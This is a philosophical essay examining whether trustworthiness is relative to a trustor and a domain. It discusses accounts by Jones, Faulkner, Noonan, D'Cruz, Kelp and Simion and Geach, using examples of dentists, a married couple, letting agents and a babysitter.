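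Because the second clause is conditional, it separates what B already does from how B would respond to A. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used them to tell the time. Jones thinks Kant probably was trustworthy to them in this, because he was obliging and would have taken their dependence as a reason if he had known about it. His regular habits did not show this, since he did not keep them for the neighbours' sake. If he had been surly but had the same habits, the neighbours could still have told the time by them, but he would not have been trustworthy.

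Such a conditional can be true too easily. Suppose Kirton's lazy friend has no intention of looking after anyone's cat, but would be so touched to receive the key that the laziness would vanish. The friend would look after the cat if somebody counted on it, so under the definition the friend is already trustworthy. That seems wrong about the friend's present character, though it need not bother a cat owner. Jones could avoid this result by asking how B would respond with B's present motives.

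Jones's requirement that B grasp what A is counting on B for can be hard to meet, because A is rarely counting on something as clear as a specific action. Often A is counting on B to help with a loosely defined project or to take care of something A values. A dentist might mention a patient's pregnancy to the patient's mother in the waiting room, assuming she knew. The dentist could have kept quiet and would have wanted to, but didn't realise the patient was counting on it. This sensitivity also varies with the domain, since the same dentist may notice the smallest sign of a patient's pain.

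### How large is a domain?

Kirton reports that the usual formula for trust names a single action instead of a domain. Jones thinks that even if this formula were acceptable for trust, it would suit trustworthiness less well, because trustworthiness has "a certain breadth" and must extend beyond a specific action. A patient can sensibly trust a dentist to polish one tooth, but it would be much odder to call the dentist trustworthy in polishing that tooth and nothing else.

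Very small domains also seem to make trustworthiness too easy to achieve. The gossiping dentist keeps dull secrets, and a thief doesn't take sums too small to be worth stealing. If we can make a domain as narrow as we like, we can excuse any failure by redrawing the domain to exclude it.

Whole roles are too broad to use as domains for some purposes. Keeping patients' confidences is part of a dentist's job, so a dentist who gossips about her patients is not trustworthy in dentistry as a profession, even if her fillings are good. Smart and colleagues get their contrast by choosing a narrower domain, the performance of certain dental procedures. Two patients who agree on every fact about a dentist can therefore give opposite answers to "Is she trustworthy as a dentist?" because one is thinking of the procedures and the other of the profession, and they can resolve the disagreement by specifying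 the domain.

Drawing the boundaries of trustworthiness by skill works for Robbins's wife, since editing, medicine and flying take different training, but it is less help with the dentist. Keeping quiet about a patient's divorce takes the same ability as keeping quiet about their gums, but a dentist might do only one.

Obligations could also separate the things a person is trustworthy in. Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, analyse being trustworthy in keeping someone's secrets as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A professional duty of confidentiality would then separate what patients say in the chair from what the dentist hears at a party. This works well where duties are written down, but friends count on one another for much that no one has spelled out, and it can be hard to say where one obligation ends and the next begins.

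Jones's demand that the concept of trustworthiness support useful generalisations suggests a better way to divide domains. It makes sense to group activities into one domain if B's conduct in some of them is good evidence about B's conduct in the rest. A dentist who has done twenty careful fillings will probably do the next one carefully, so fillings belong together, but they are poor evidence about whether the dentist keeps secrets. Another dentist may be conscientious about everything that happens in the surgery, and for that dentist teeth and secrets could form a single domain. The boundaries can therefore differ between trustees, and nobody could list all the domains in advance.

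The thief's record with small sums also supports good predictions, so this guide alone would not rule out the thief's domain. Jones's second clause does rule it out. The thief leaves the coins because they aren't worth taking, regardless of the owner's dependence, so the thief isn't trustworthy even with small change. The same is true of the dentist with dull secrets, if the dentist keeps them only because nobody would want to hear them.

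### Is everyone endlessly untrustworthy?

The example of Robbins's wife leads Smart and colleagues to a puzzle. Plausibly, there are only finitely many things a person can do but infinitely many they can't. If inability makes people untrustworthy, everyone is infinitely untrustworthy, and it is hard to see how anyone could become less so. Even if Robbins's wife qualified as a pilot, there would still be infinitely many things she couldn't do.

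The count depends on how we divide the domains. Flying is one thing she can't do, or several hundred if each type of aircraft counts separately. Editing is one thing she can do, but editing a paper on trust and editing one on taxes could count as two, and we could keep adding topics. If we can divide domains as finely as we like, we can make either list as long as we like, so the lengths of the lists don't measure how trustworthy she is.

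Even if the counting worked, the puzzle would still treat "not trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" as the same thing. A toddler has no job but isn't unemployed, because being unemployed requires being available for work. Similarly, being untrustworthy in D may require more than not being trustworthy in D.

Jones's definition gives conditions only for being trustworthy. If B fails either condition, B is not trustworthy in D, so Robbins's wife is not trustworthy in flying or in many other matters. The definition leaves open whether she is untrustworthy in any of them.

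We would call a healer untrustworthy in medicine if the healer knew no medicine but treated whoever came, even out of a sincere longing to help the sick. O'Neill has milder examples among her own friends, some of whom are very confident in their abilities and overestimate them. These examples count against settling the matter by reserving "untrustworthy" for failures of will, which would make the dentist untrustworthy with secrets and Robbins's wife neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy with planes.

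The healer and the gossiping dentist both let people depend on them in matters where they are not dependable. This suggests that B is untrustworthy in D if B would accept A's dependence in D, or holds a role that invites it, but lacks the competence or the will to meet it. Hawley's commitment account supports this, since a person who never undertakes to fly a plane has no commitment to fly one that they could fail to meet. Smart and colleagues say that Robbins's wife would not be trustworthy if she agreed to fly knowing she couldn't, but they also argue that her inability does not count against her at all as long as she would refuse.

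There is a similar middle ground for the trustor, between trust and distrust. Kirton points out that people who deeply trust their partners or close friends may not trust them to mend the boiler, and that this need not bring distrust into the relationship. The same applies to ordinary questions of fact. Kirton imagines a friend who insists that an embarrassing incident happened at her birthday two years ago, when you are convinced that it was three. You don't trust her on this, but you needn't think she is a liar or otherwise think badly of her. Jason D'Cruz, who argues that trust is specific to a domain, also allows for a state of neither trust nor distrust.

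A passenger can decide not to board a plane just by knowing that the person at the controls is not trustworthy with planes. The difference between not being trustworthy and being untrustworthy matters more when we ask what the trustee has done wrong. Suppose a surgeon's hands begin to shake. The surgeon is no longer competent to operate, and so no longer trustworthy in surgery, but has not yet wronged anybody. If the surgeon notices the tremor and still keeps the next day's appointments, the surgeon has become untrustworthy, even if the tremor is no worse.

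## Whether trusting a person comes before trusting them with a task

Ruth married Daniel twenty years ago and trusts him wholeheartedly. She leaves her diary on the desk, never wonders where he is in the evenings, and wants him to make her medical decisions if she becomes unable to. But she has never let him do the household accounts. When she says "I trust Daniel", she could be describing a single attitude towards him or summing up a long list of things she trusts him to do, which doesn't include the accounts.

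Philosophers disagree about whether trusting a person explains trusting them to do particular things, or the other way around. The answer may matter for trustworthiness too. If trusting people to do particular things is more basic, we would expect trustworthiness to concern particular things as well. If trusting the person is more basic, trustworthiness may be a trait of the whole person.

### Is "I trust Daniel" shorthand?

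Kelsall (2022) reports in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’* that Hardin treated "A trusts B" as shorthand for many three-place relations, in each of which A trusts B to do something. On this view, "I trust Daniel" nearly always leaves out what Daniel is trusted to do, and a listener can ask, "To do what?"

Most philosophers of trust agree that the three-place form is basic, a view Carter and Simion call "three-place fundamentalism" in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hawley's version is the easiest to test. For her, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B to do it because A believes B has a commitment to do it. A trusts B, with no task named, when A relies on B to fulfil whatever commitments B may have.

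If Ruth and Daniel agreed that she would do the accounts, he has no commitment to do them, and Ruth can trust him without relying on him to do them. But suppose he promised to do them every other month, and Ruth quietly redoes his sums. She then isn't relying on him to keep a commitment, so by Hawley's definition she doesn't trust him. That seems too harsh, though Hawley could require only that Ruth rely on him to keep most of his commitments, or the important ones.

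Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that no list of tasks will capture what "A trusts B" means:

- "A trusts B to do everything" is almost certainly false of any two people, because there is always a limit to what we trust others to do. Ruth trusts Daniel, but not with the accounts.
- "A trusts B to do everything within a certain range" fails because no particular task has to be in the range. Another wife might lock up her diary and still trust her husband.
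- "A trusts B to do something or other" is too weak. Ruth can trust a new plumber to mend the tap without yet trusting the plumber.

Faulkner adds that if Ruth trusts Daniel, there must be something she trusts him to do, but trusting him to do one thing doesn't imply trusting him more generally. He concludes that the two-place form is arguably more fundamental. By the same reasoning, he considers the one-place form, "A is trusting", more fundamental still, since a trusting person must trust somebody but need not trust any particular person.

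Social scientists try to measure something like this one-place trust. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) describes a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted, which deliberately leaves unspecified who they are and what is at stake. People who score high on it are more likely to volunteer and to start businesses. So general trust seems to be a real feature of people, but these correlations don't show whether it explains their trust in particular people or only summarizes it.

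Faulkner's observations about language seem right, but they don't show which form of trust is basic. A forest needs trees but doesn't need any particular one, and a tree can stand alone, yet forests still consist of trees. H. W. Noonan, who replied to Faulkner in 2021, makes the corresponding claim about trust. He thinks that once we know everything Ruth trusts Daniel to do, the context settles whether "Ruth trusts Daniel" is true. In a conversation about family life, for example, it is true if she trusts him with a significant range of family matters.

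Faulkner also makes a claim about explanation, which Noonan's claim doesn't address. Suppose a new question comes up about their daughter's schooling, and Ruth lets Daniel settle it without her because she trusts him. If trusting him only meant trusting him to do many other things, it would poorly explain her decision, unless those other things were evidence about this one. They are evidence because of what they show about Daniel. So Faulkner may be right about why Ruth trusts Daniel to do so much, even if Noonan is right about what makes it true that she trusts him.

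### Attitude and action

Another reason Faulkner sets three-place trust apart is that he thinks it is "metaphysically hybrid". On his view, "A trusts B to do X" describes an action, A's relying on B, done with and because of a trusting attitude, whereas "A trusts B" describes only the attitude.

Noonan replies that people can trust someone to do something without relying on them to do it. You might trust a shopkeeper to deliver orders on time but never buy anything from the shop. In another of his examples, a fragile friend called Tom offers to buy the drinks for a party. The host accepts only to spare Tom's feelings and isn't depending on him for the drinks, but is confident that Tom will keep his word and would be disappointed in him if he didn't. For Noonan, three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do X, consists of A believing that B has a commitment to do X and will meet it because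 B recognises it. All three forms of trust are then attitudes.

Kirton distinguishes two senses of "trust": the activity of relying on someone and a mental state of assurance. When Ruth goes into a meeting and leaves Daniel to collect the children, she trusts him in the active sense. Even on days when she collects them herself, she is confident that he would do it if she asked. This assurance is about a task but involves no action, so Noonan seems right that naming a task doesn't turn trust into a mixture of attitude and action.

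Faulkner also appeals to infants, drawing on Baier's proposal that an account of trust should not require concepts or abilities that a small child lacks. To trust its mother to feed it, in the full three-place sense, an infant would have to imagine the situation from her side and think of her as seeing its dependence as a reason. But it could trust her without thinking this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Jones made a related objection in 2004, that three-place analyses leave out "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

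Noonan answers that an infant trusts its mother only as a dog trusts its master to put food on the floor. The infant expects something to happen but has no thoughts about commitments. This may underrate infants. But even if they have two-place trust, that shows only that two-place trust comes first in a person's life. Ruth limits her trust in Daniel in a way no infant could, so her trust may have a different structure.

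### Love, distrust and a gambling husband

Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton argued in 2017 that trust might be like love and friendship. They say hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as a three-place relation, in which he loves her for her wit or any other quality. Carter and Simion note that a defender of three-place trust could reply either that such an analysis of love is not so bad or that trust isn't like love in this respect.

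Ruth's marriage supports the reply that trust is different from love. "I trust Daniel, except with the accounts" is an ordinary remark, but "I love Daniel, except with the accounts" makes no sense.

Fischer (2024), in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, allows for exceptions in love too, since Antony can love Cleopatra without loving her spending habits. Fischer suggests that two-place trust may begin when we stop identifying the domains in which we trust someone and start identifying the exceptions. Ruth, for example, could not easily list everything she trusts Daniel with, but she can easily name the one exception. With the plumber, she can easily name what she trusts him with, but not everything she doesn't. On this suggestion, though, her trust in Daniel and her trust in the plumber could differ only in degree, which gives us no reason to think that either kind is basic.

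Domenicucci and Holton also argue from distrust. We say that we trust people to do things, but not that we distrust them to do things; we simply distrust them. Faulkner makes the same observation, and thinks that trust and distrust are properly parallel only if we take trust in the person as the basic form.

The point about English is correct, but it is weak evidence. "I don't trust him to tell me the truth about money" normally conveys distrust and not just an absence of trust, so English may not need a similar construction with "distrust". "Ruth suspects Daniel of gambling" also specifies an act, and suspicion is close to distrust. Philosophers have also given accounts of distrusting someone to do something. Hawley defines it as believing that the person has a commitment to do it but not relying on them to meet that commitment, and Tallant (2022) offers a theory of it in *Trusting What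 Ought to Happen*.

In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz partly agrees with Domenicucci and Holton but proposes that A can distrust B in a domain. D'Cruz admits that distrust is harder to confine than trust. If you distrust an electrician's wiring, it is probably because they offered to do it and you suspect they don't know their limits, so you will also be wary if they offer to do the plumbing. Doubts about someone's goodwill spread further than doubts about their skill, though perhaps not to everything.

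It matters why Ruth keeps the accounts to herself. If Daniel can't add up and cheerfully admits it, she has no reason to distrust him about anything else. If he once gambled away the rent and hid the letters from the bank, she has reason to distrust him about money, and she could hardly go on trusting him wholeheartedly, because he could be hiding other things too. Domenicucci and Holton are right that distrust of someone's motives tends to become distrust of the person. But a person who is bad at sums can still be trusted completely in other matters, which is hard to explain on their comparison of trust with love.

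Faulkner also claims that in a marriage like Ruth and Daniel's, a wife who trusts her husband takes his faithfulness for granted rather than trusting him *not to have an affair*. If she stopped taking it for granted, she would already distrust him. Noonan objects that he does trust his wife not to have an affair, and that only saying so would cause trouble. D'Cruz doubts that people who stop trusting someone always distrust them. If you learned that someone with an excellent record never had any choice but to be reliable, you would lose your grounds for trusting them, but you might have no view about them rather than a bad one.

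### Trust in a domain and trust in a role

D'Cruz (2018) argues in *Trust within Limits* that the basic form of trust is "A trusts B in domain D", rather than trust in a person or trust with a task. This view explains how people who trust wisely can be so discriminating. It also fits Ruth, who doesn't keep a list of tasks. She trusts Daniel with the children, with secrets and with her medical care, including questions that neither of them has foreseen.

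But these matters have little in common as activities. If Ruth thinks of them together, it is because she believes they all depend on Daniel's kindness and good sense, whereas the accounts depend on arithmetic. Her opinion of Daniel determines where one domain ends and another begins, which supports those who start with the person. D'Cruz can accept this, because having a high opinion of somebody isn't the same as trusting them. Ruth may think just as well of her neighbour's husband without ever having thought of trusting him with anything.

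Kelsall adds a place for B's role, holding that whenever A trusts B to do something, A also trusts B *as* something, such as a friend or a doctor. In one case, John tells a secret to Charlie, who promises to keep it and does, but only to win favour with a rich and well-connected man. Charlie secretly dislikes John. He has done what John trusted him to do, but he isn't trustworthy, because John trusted him as a friend and friends act out of goodwill. In another case, a Christian vows to help a beggar purely out of religious duty. She has no goodwill towards him either, but he can still trust her, because he trusts her as a Christian and not as a friend.

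Someone who agrees with Hardin could say that "I trust you as a friend" is also shorthand, in this case for a list of tasks and the motives for doing them. Kelsall grants that this reduction may be possible, but maintains that the role still shapes what we expect when we trust someone with a task.

This explains why the accounts needn't trouble Ruth. She trusts Daniel as a husband, and few couples think that a good husband has to be good at sums. Hiding the bank's letters, however, does bear on whether he is a good husband. Roles are less helpful where people have almost no relationship. Kelsall counts even anonymous players in a laboratory game as trusting each other as strangers, and notes that researchers use this anonymity to predict less trust. But knowing that someone is a stranger gives us little idea of what they are supposed to do, unlike knowing that they are a husband or a doctor.

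Trusting a person may come first in some cases, and trusting them with a task in others. Ruth lets Daniel decide about their daughter's schooling because she trusts him, but if she ever comes to trust the plumber, it will be because of the taps and boilers the plumber has mended. Simpson thinks people use the word "trust" for so many things that it is a mistake to look for *the* attitude of trust. Simpson is discussing whether trust is a kind of belief, but the point applies here too.

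### Does trust in a person need a trait to match?

In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones holds that trust is the fitting response to trustworthiness, and concludes that an account of either one limits what we can say about the other. If trusting people means being optimistic about their goodwill, we can't define trustworthiness as having motives strong enough to get the job done, because trustworthy people might then lack the goodwill we expect of them. If trustworthiness requires integrity, trust can't be merely expecting a good result, because it would then be a response to people's reliability rather than their trustworthiness.

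Faulkner's view that trust in a person is basic may seem to imply an equally basic trait of being trustworthy to someone, with no domain attached. This inference assumes that trust and trustworthiness must have the same number of places. Jones, for example, gives trustworthiness three places "like trust".

Jones's principle doesn't require this. Suppose Ruth is afraid of a dog, with no particular injury in mind. Her fear is fitting if the dog is dangerous, but its dangerousness may consist entirely in its tendency to bite people, chase cyclists and knock over children. In the same way, Ruth's trust in Daniel is fitting if he is trustworthy to her, and this may consist in his being trustworthy to her in a great many domains. The principle requires that Daniel be trustworthy to Ruth, but not that he have a further trait beyond his trustworthiness in those domains.

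Trust always involves someone who does the trusting, but trustworthiness need not be relative to a trustor. Similarly, "Ruth admires Daniel" relates two people, while "Daniel is admirable" mentions only one. Whether trustworthiness is relative to a trustor depends on cases like that of Jane, Sarah and Bill, and settling which form of trust is basic would not answer the question.

Faulkner also argues directly that trustworthiness can't simply be doing what one is trusted to do. Suppose A is set on a plan that will do no good and asks to borrow B's car for it. B sees this and refuses. A feels let down, but Faulkner thinks B did the trustworthy thing.

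Faulkner draws the same lesson from Hawley's example, in which her colleagues may be planning to buy her champagne. They wouldn't want her to trust them to buy it, because they mean it as a treat. In his view, such trust would also wrongly imply that they were untrustworthy if they didn't buy it. He concludes that trustworthiness means doing the appropriate thing, whatever that turns out to be, and that this is all we expect of people when we simply trust them.

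Both cases show that trustworthy people needn't do everything others count on them to do, but a three-place account can allow for this. Noonan retells the car story with a father and his wayward teenage son. The father has many commitments to his son, but giving him the means to endanger himself is not one of them, so the father can refuse and still be trustworthy. Jones's definition applies to a domain rather than a single deed, and under it a more pressing reason can outweigh A's dependence.

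Faulkner's standard also has two problems. If being trustworthy just means doing the right thing, it becomes hard to tell a trustworthy person from a good one, and corrupt officials who never let one another down could not be trustworthy to one another. Faulkner can reply that the demand on B still comes from A's dependence on B, an idea he takes from the philosopher Knud Ejler Løgstrup. B's trustworthiness would then still involve A, since what B ought to do would depend on who needs B and for what. But the corrupt officials still could not count as trustworthy to one another.

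### Which view do most philosophers hold?

Smart and colleagues say that most theories of trustworthiness are relativist. But Carter, describing the same small literature in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, says that philosophers of trustworthiness have mainly studied the one-place form, while philosophers of trust concentrate on the three-place form.

Their examples partly differ. Smart and colleagues illustrate relativism with Jones's domains and Robbins's remarks about his wife, while Carter's list includes Baier, Gambetta, Hawley, Potter, and Kelp and Simion. But Carter also lists Jones, although her definition names both a trustor and a domain.

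Carter can include Jones because he is contrasting what the trustor does with what the trustee is. People trust on particular occasions, whereas a trustworthy person has a disposition that lasts between occasions, and Jones also attributes this disposition to the trustee, B. Smart and colleagues are asking whether we can describe the disposition without mentioning a trustor or a domain, and on Jones's account we can't. Even Carter's brief summary of the group of views that includes hers refers to goodwill "towards the trustor".

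The two also use "one-place" for claims of different strength. For Smart and colleagues, the one-place view allows that B can be equally trustworthy to all actual and potential trustors, across a range of situations. Carter uses the term only for the form "B is trustworthy", and someone could explain what that sentence means without thinking that anybody is trustworthy to everyone. Kelp and Simion's obligation account, for example, doesn't mention a trustor, so Carter can call it one-place. But people usually owe obligations to somebody in particular, so a relativist may suspect that the account still implicitly includes the trustor as one of the people to whom B has obligations.

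## What "she is trustworthy" says when nothing is added

Nora applies to rent a flat, and the owner rings her previous landlord for a reference. The landlord says only, "She's trustworthy." The owner has learned something useful, although the landlord didn't say who can trust her or with what.

Whether she has learned an absolute fact about Nora depends partly on what "absolute" means. Smart et al. and Carter already use "one-place" for claims of different strength, and people use "absolute" even more loosely.

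### Four meanings of "absolute"

Smart and colleagues describe the absolutist view, and the relativist view that they contrast with it, in several ways. Their descriptions contain four separate claims that an absolutist might make:

- The sentence "B is trustworthy" is complete without a trustor or a domain.
- B's trustworthiness is intrinsic, so an exact duplicate of B would share it.
- B is trustworthy to everyone in everything.
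- B is equally trustworthy to everyone.

A complete sentence can describe an extrinsic property. "Nora is married" names only Nora, yet an exact duplicate of her who had never met her husband would be single. An intrinsic property may also take a longer sentence to describe. Jane's readiness to help Sarah is plausibly a fact about Jane alone, but we have to mention Sarah to describe it.

Being trustworthy to everyone need not be intrinsic either. A shopkeeper on a small island might deal honestly with all the islanders because she needs every customer. Hardin bases trustworthiness on an interest in keeping relationships going, so on his account she is trustworthy to every islander. But an exact duplicate of her in an airport shop, where few customers return, might cheat all of her customers.

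Someone can be equally trustworthy to everyone without being trustworthy. A swindler who cheats every customer is equally trustworthy to all of them, since none of them should trust him at all. Someone might also be trustworthy to everyone but not equally so, such as a woman who always kept her word to her sister and nearly always kept it to strangers.

Jane's treatment of Bill therefore shows that she isn't trustworthy to everyone, and that she isn't equally trustworthy to Sarah and Bill. It doesn't yet show that "Jane is trustworthy" is false or incomplete. "Jane is punctual" can be true even if she was late on Tuesday, and "Jane is trustworthy" might allow exceptions too. Smart and colleagues end up defending another kind of equality, between mistaken expectations rather than between the people who hold them.

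### What the hearer might fill in

Smart and colleagues remark that, for a relativist, calling a national identification system trustworthy is "at best, elliptical". The speaker must have some community of trustors in mind, even without naming it. This fits Nora's reference well. If the owner had asked "Trustworthy with what?", the landlord could have answered "With the rent, and with looking after the place", and would only have been spelling out what he meant.

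It fits other occasions less well. Suppose that fifty years later a friend says at Nora's funeral that she was trustworthy. The friend may have no particular domain in mind, and might struggle to name one if asked. The listeners then have nothing definite to fill in.

The friend probably doesn't mean that Nora was trustworthy to everyone in everything. That would be false, because Nora couldn't fly a plane and a burglar couldn't have relied on her as a lookout, yet nobody at the funeral would think to object on those grounds. It would also be false of everybody else, so it is hard to see why anyone would say it.

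A more natural reading is that people who counted on Nora could generally rely on her. Linguists call such sentences generic. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three, and "Nora was trustworthy" can be true even though she once forgot to post a letter. This reading fits the view that trustworthiness is a disposition, because a person can occasionally fail to act on a disposition without losing it.

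But generic sentences are a poor guide to how many exceptions there are, or who they are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only female ducks lay them, and "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't. Suppose an agent who manages rented flats deals honestly with most tenants but keeps the deposits of foreign students. The agent is by and large honest. That would be a fair summary of each tenant's risk if the agent stole from tenants at random, but local tenants run no risk and foreign students are almost certain to lose their money.

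### From many relations to one verdict

We could try to measure how far B's trustworthiness extends instead of saying "by and large". In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts use Jones's relative notion of trustworthiness to define one that allows for this.

Jones noticed that a trustworthy person is of limited use if nobody can tell who is trustworthy. People who need help must guess whom to ask, and the trustworthy person gets no credit. Jones therefore describes a richer kind of trustworthiness. B has it towards A if there are some domains in which A can count on B, and B is willing and able to signal reliably to A which domains these are. As before, A can count on B only where B is competent and responsive to A's dependence.

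Alfano and Huijts replace A with other people in general. B is *globally* richly trustworthy to the extent that there are some domains in which others can count on B, and B is willing and able to signal reliably to them which domains those are. They write "to the extent that" instead of "if and only if" because they think nobody could be richly trustworthy towards every potential partner. Global trustworthiness therefore comes in degrees, which vary with whom B is trustworthy towards, in which domains, and how compelling B finds people's dependence.

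A relativist can accept everything in the definition of global trustworthiness, although the word "global" might suggest the absolutist view. A football team's place in the league is a property of the team, and we can state it without naming any opponent, but it consists entirely in results against particular opponents. In the same way, B's global trustworthiness consists in B's relations to particular people.

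Rich trustworthiness is not intrinsic either, because a reliable signal needs somebody able to receive it. If the townspeople ignore the honest locksmith because of a foreign accent, the locksmith may be unable to signal anything to them. The same locksmith would be more richly trustworthy in a less prejudiced town, though no more honest.

Comparing people's global trustworthiness also requires a rule for weighing how many people they are trustworthy to against how much they would do for each. Someone who would do anything for five friends and someone who would do small favours for five hundred strangers both have some global trustworthiness, but it isn't obvious who has more.

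D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) explain in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that many ordinary adjectives raise the same difficulty. Whether Suzy is healthy depends on her heart, muscles, bones, freedom from disease and more. To say that she is healthier overall than Bill, we need a way to combine these dimensions, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden call an aggregation function. "Trustworthy" seems to work like "healthy", with a separate dimension for each combination of a trustor and a domain.

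An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. B and C are letting agents. A1 is a local tenant and A2 is a foreign student, and each stands for many tenants of the same kind. Domain 1 is returning deposits and domain 2 is getting repairs done. The numbers are the rates at which each agent comes through when a tenant counts on them:

| | A1, deposits | A1, repairs | A2, deposits | A2, repairs |
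|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If we take a plain average of the four rates, B is slightly ahead, with 0.86 to C's 0.85. If we judge each agent by its worst rate, C is far ahead, with 0.85 to B's 0.60. If we count the columns in which each agent reaches 0.90, B wins by three to none.

The plain average treats the two kinds of tenant as equally numerous. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of tenants are like A2. B's average is 0.97 for A1 and 0.75 for A2, so B's overall rate is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.794. C still scores 0.85 and is now ahead. C overtakes B when tenants like A2 make up about 55 per cent of the total. By this measure, one agent could therefore become more trustworthy than the other because a new university nearby changed the mix of tenants, even though neither agent had changed.

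That result is strange if trustworthiness is supposed to be a feature of the agent's character, but not if we want to know how often the agent's tenants get what they are counting on. The worst-case rule doesn't depend on how many tenants there are of each kind, but it would let one badly treated tenant determine the verdict on an agent who served ten thousand others perfectly.

C is equally trustworthy to everyone and B is not, but this doesn't make C more trustworthy than B. A third agent who came through half the time for everyone would be as even-handed as C, but worse than B for every tenant in the table.

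D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that when several rules are admissible in a context, the comparison is vague. In their example, Bill has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. They compare him with a series of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and bones than his, but each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy isn't as healthy as Bill and the last one is, but we can't say where in the series the change happens.

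We can build a similar series for the agents by raising B's rate for A2's repairs from 0.60 in steps of 0.01. At 0.60, whether B ranks ahead of C depends on the rule we use. By 0.86, B does better than C in every column, so B ranks ahead under any sensible rule. There is no obvious point in between at which B becomes the more trustworthy agent.

Some philosophers would say that in the disputed cases neither agent is at least as trustworthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one of them is, but that it is indeterminate which. Neither view helps a tenant choose between the agents.

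They also mention the linguist Christopher Kennedy's suggestion that such adjectives are ambiguous. A "large" city may be large in population or in area. "Trustworthy" might similarly have one meaning for deposits and another for repairs, so B and C would need no overall comparison. But a tenant who has to hire one agent for both can sensibly ask which agent is more trustworthy, even if the question has no exact answer.

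### A threshold on obligations

Kelp and Simion's obligation account explains the bare sentence without taking an average. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin with single acts and work up to "B is trustworthy" in three steps:

1. B is maximally trustworthy to do something if and only if B has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil B's obligations to do it.
2. The closer B comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy B is to do it.
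3. "B is trustworthy" is true in a context if and only if B comes close enough to the maximum, for all acts, to pass a threshold that depends on the context.

*Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023) illustrates the first two steps with washing dishes. George generally washes the dishes when it is his job, but he may not if the Eurovision final is on or if he is about to finish a book. Ann may also skip them for Eurovision, but not for a book, so she is more trustworthy with the dishes. The strength of the disposition is the probability that someone will meet an obligation they have, given suitable conditions. Conditions aren't suitable when a water main has burst, so leaving the dishes unwashed then wouldn't count against either of them.

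Whether George is trustworthy with the dishes depends on the standard applied, even if his habits stay the same. He may well be trustworthy if he and Ann are somebody's teenage children, but perhaps not if they are professional dishwashers in a restaurant.

Simion and Kelp hold that when someone says "George is trustworthy" without naming an act, the context settles the claim's breadth and depth. Breadth concerns which acts count, and so limits the "all acts" in the third step. Depth concerns how strong George's disposition to do each of them has to be. Parents hiring George for the evening care whether he will watch the children and feed them, but not whether he files his tax return on time. They may want near certainty that he will keep the toddler away from the stairs, and settle for much less on tidying up the toys.

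There may be several acceptable sets of acts, and George needs to be trustworthy enough in every act in at least one of them. Simion and Kelp allow for this because people can be trustworthy in different ways. One babysitter might cook supper and help with homework, while another orders pizza and takes the children to football, and the parents could reasonably call both trustworthy.

Within a set, however, exceeding the threshold for one act doesn't make up for missing it for another. Reading bedtime stories well doesn't make up for leaving a toddler alone in the bath. This seems closer to how people judge babysitters than averaging is. In the invented example, if all four columns count and the threshold is 0.80 in each, C is trustworthy and B isn't, even though B has the higher average.

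The account also needs to deal with acts that B has no obligation to perform, such as flying a plane in the case of Robbins's wife. According to Simion and Willard-Kyle, someone with no obligation to do something can only trivially be trustworthy to do it. This suggests that she trivially passes the test for flying. But Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, hold that a video recommender with no obligation to prevent conspiracy theorising is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing it. By this reasoning, Robbins's wife fails the test for flying.

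We might instead ask what she would do if she acquired the obligation. This suits a disposition best, since a disposition can exist before anything triggers it. But she fails this test too, because she would crash. So the limit on breadth matters a great deal to the account. Her inability to fly doesn't stop her from being trustworthy, because hardly anyone who discusses her trustworthiness is thinking of flying.

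### George the babysitter

Simion and Kelp call "George is trustworthy" a predicative ascription and "George is a trustworthy babysitter" an attributive one. In the attributive sentence, the word "babysitter" narrows down the acts that count, and the speakers' practical interests narrow them further. In the predicative sentence, only the speakers' interests narrow them.

They take the labels "predicative" and "attributive" from Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956), which uses them for a logical difference between adjectives. "Red" is predicative because "this is a red car" splits into "this is a car" and "this is red". Adjectives that don't split off like this are attributive. Geach imagines seeing that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they can conclude that it is a red car. Two people couldn't find out that something is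 a good car by one learning that it is a car and the other that it is good. "Big" is attributive too. If "a big flea" meant "a flea, and big", a big flea would be a big animal.

"Trustworthy" is attributive by this test. Suppose George also sells used cars. If "George is a trustworthy babysitter" split into "George is a babysitter" and "George is trustworthy", we could combine the second part with the fact that he sells cars and conclude that he is a trustworthy car dealer, which may be false.

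Geach argues that "good" is always attributive in this logical sense, even when it stands alone after "is". In his view nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so. When we call someone or something good and give only a name, listeners rely on the name to know what kind of thing we mean. "Seggie" might be the name of a man, a dog, a village or a Highland stream, and listeners who don't know which can't follow the conversation. If Seggie is a man, "Seggie is good" means he is a good man or, in the right context, a good deerstalker. Danielsson, who defends Geach against later objections, takes the thesis to be that every meaningful use of "good" either comes with a noun or could be rephrased with one.

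If "trustworthy" behaves like "good", "George is trustworthy" means that he is a trustworthy something. This is close to the elliptical reading, but it has the advantage that listeners can still supply the word "person" when the friend at Nora's funeral has no domain in mind.

It is less clear what someone has to do to be "a trustworthy person". We know what a good knife is because we know what knives are for, but people aren't for anything in particular. Geach admits that working out what "good man" means from what "man" means is much harder than in his other examples, though he thinks it possible.

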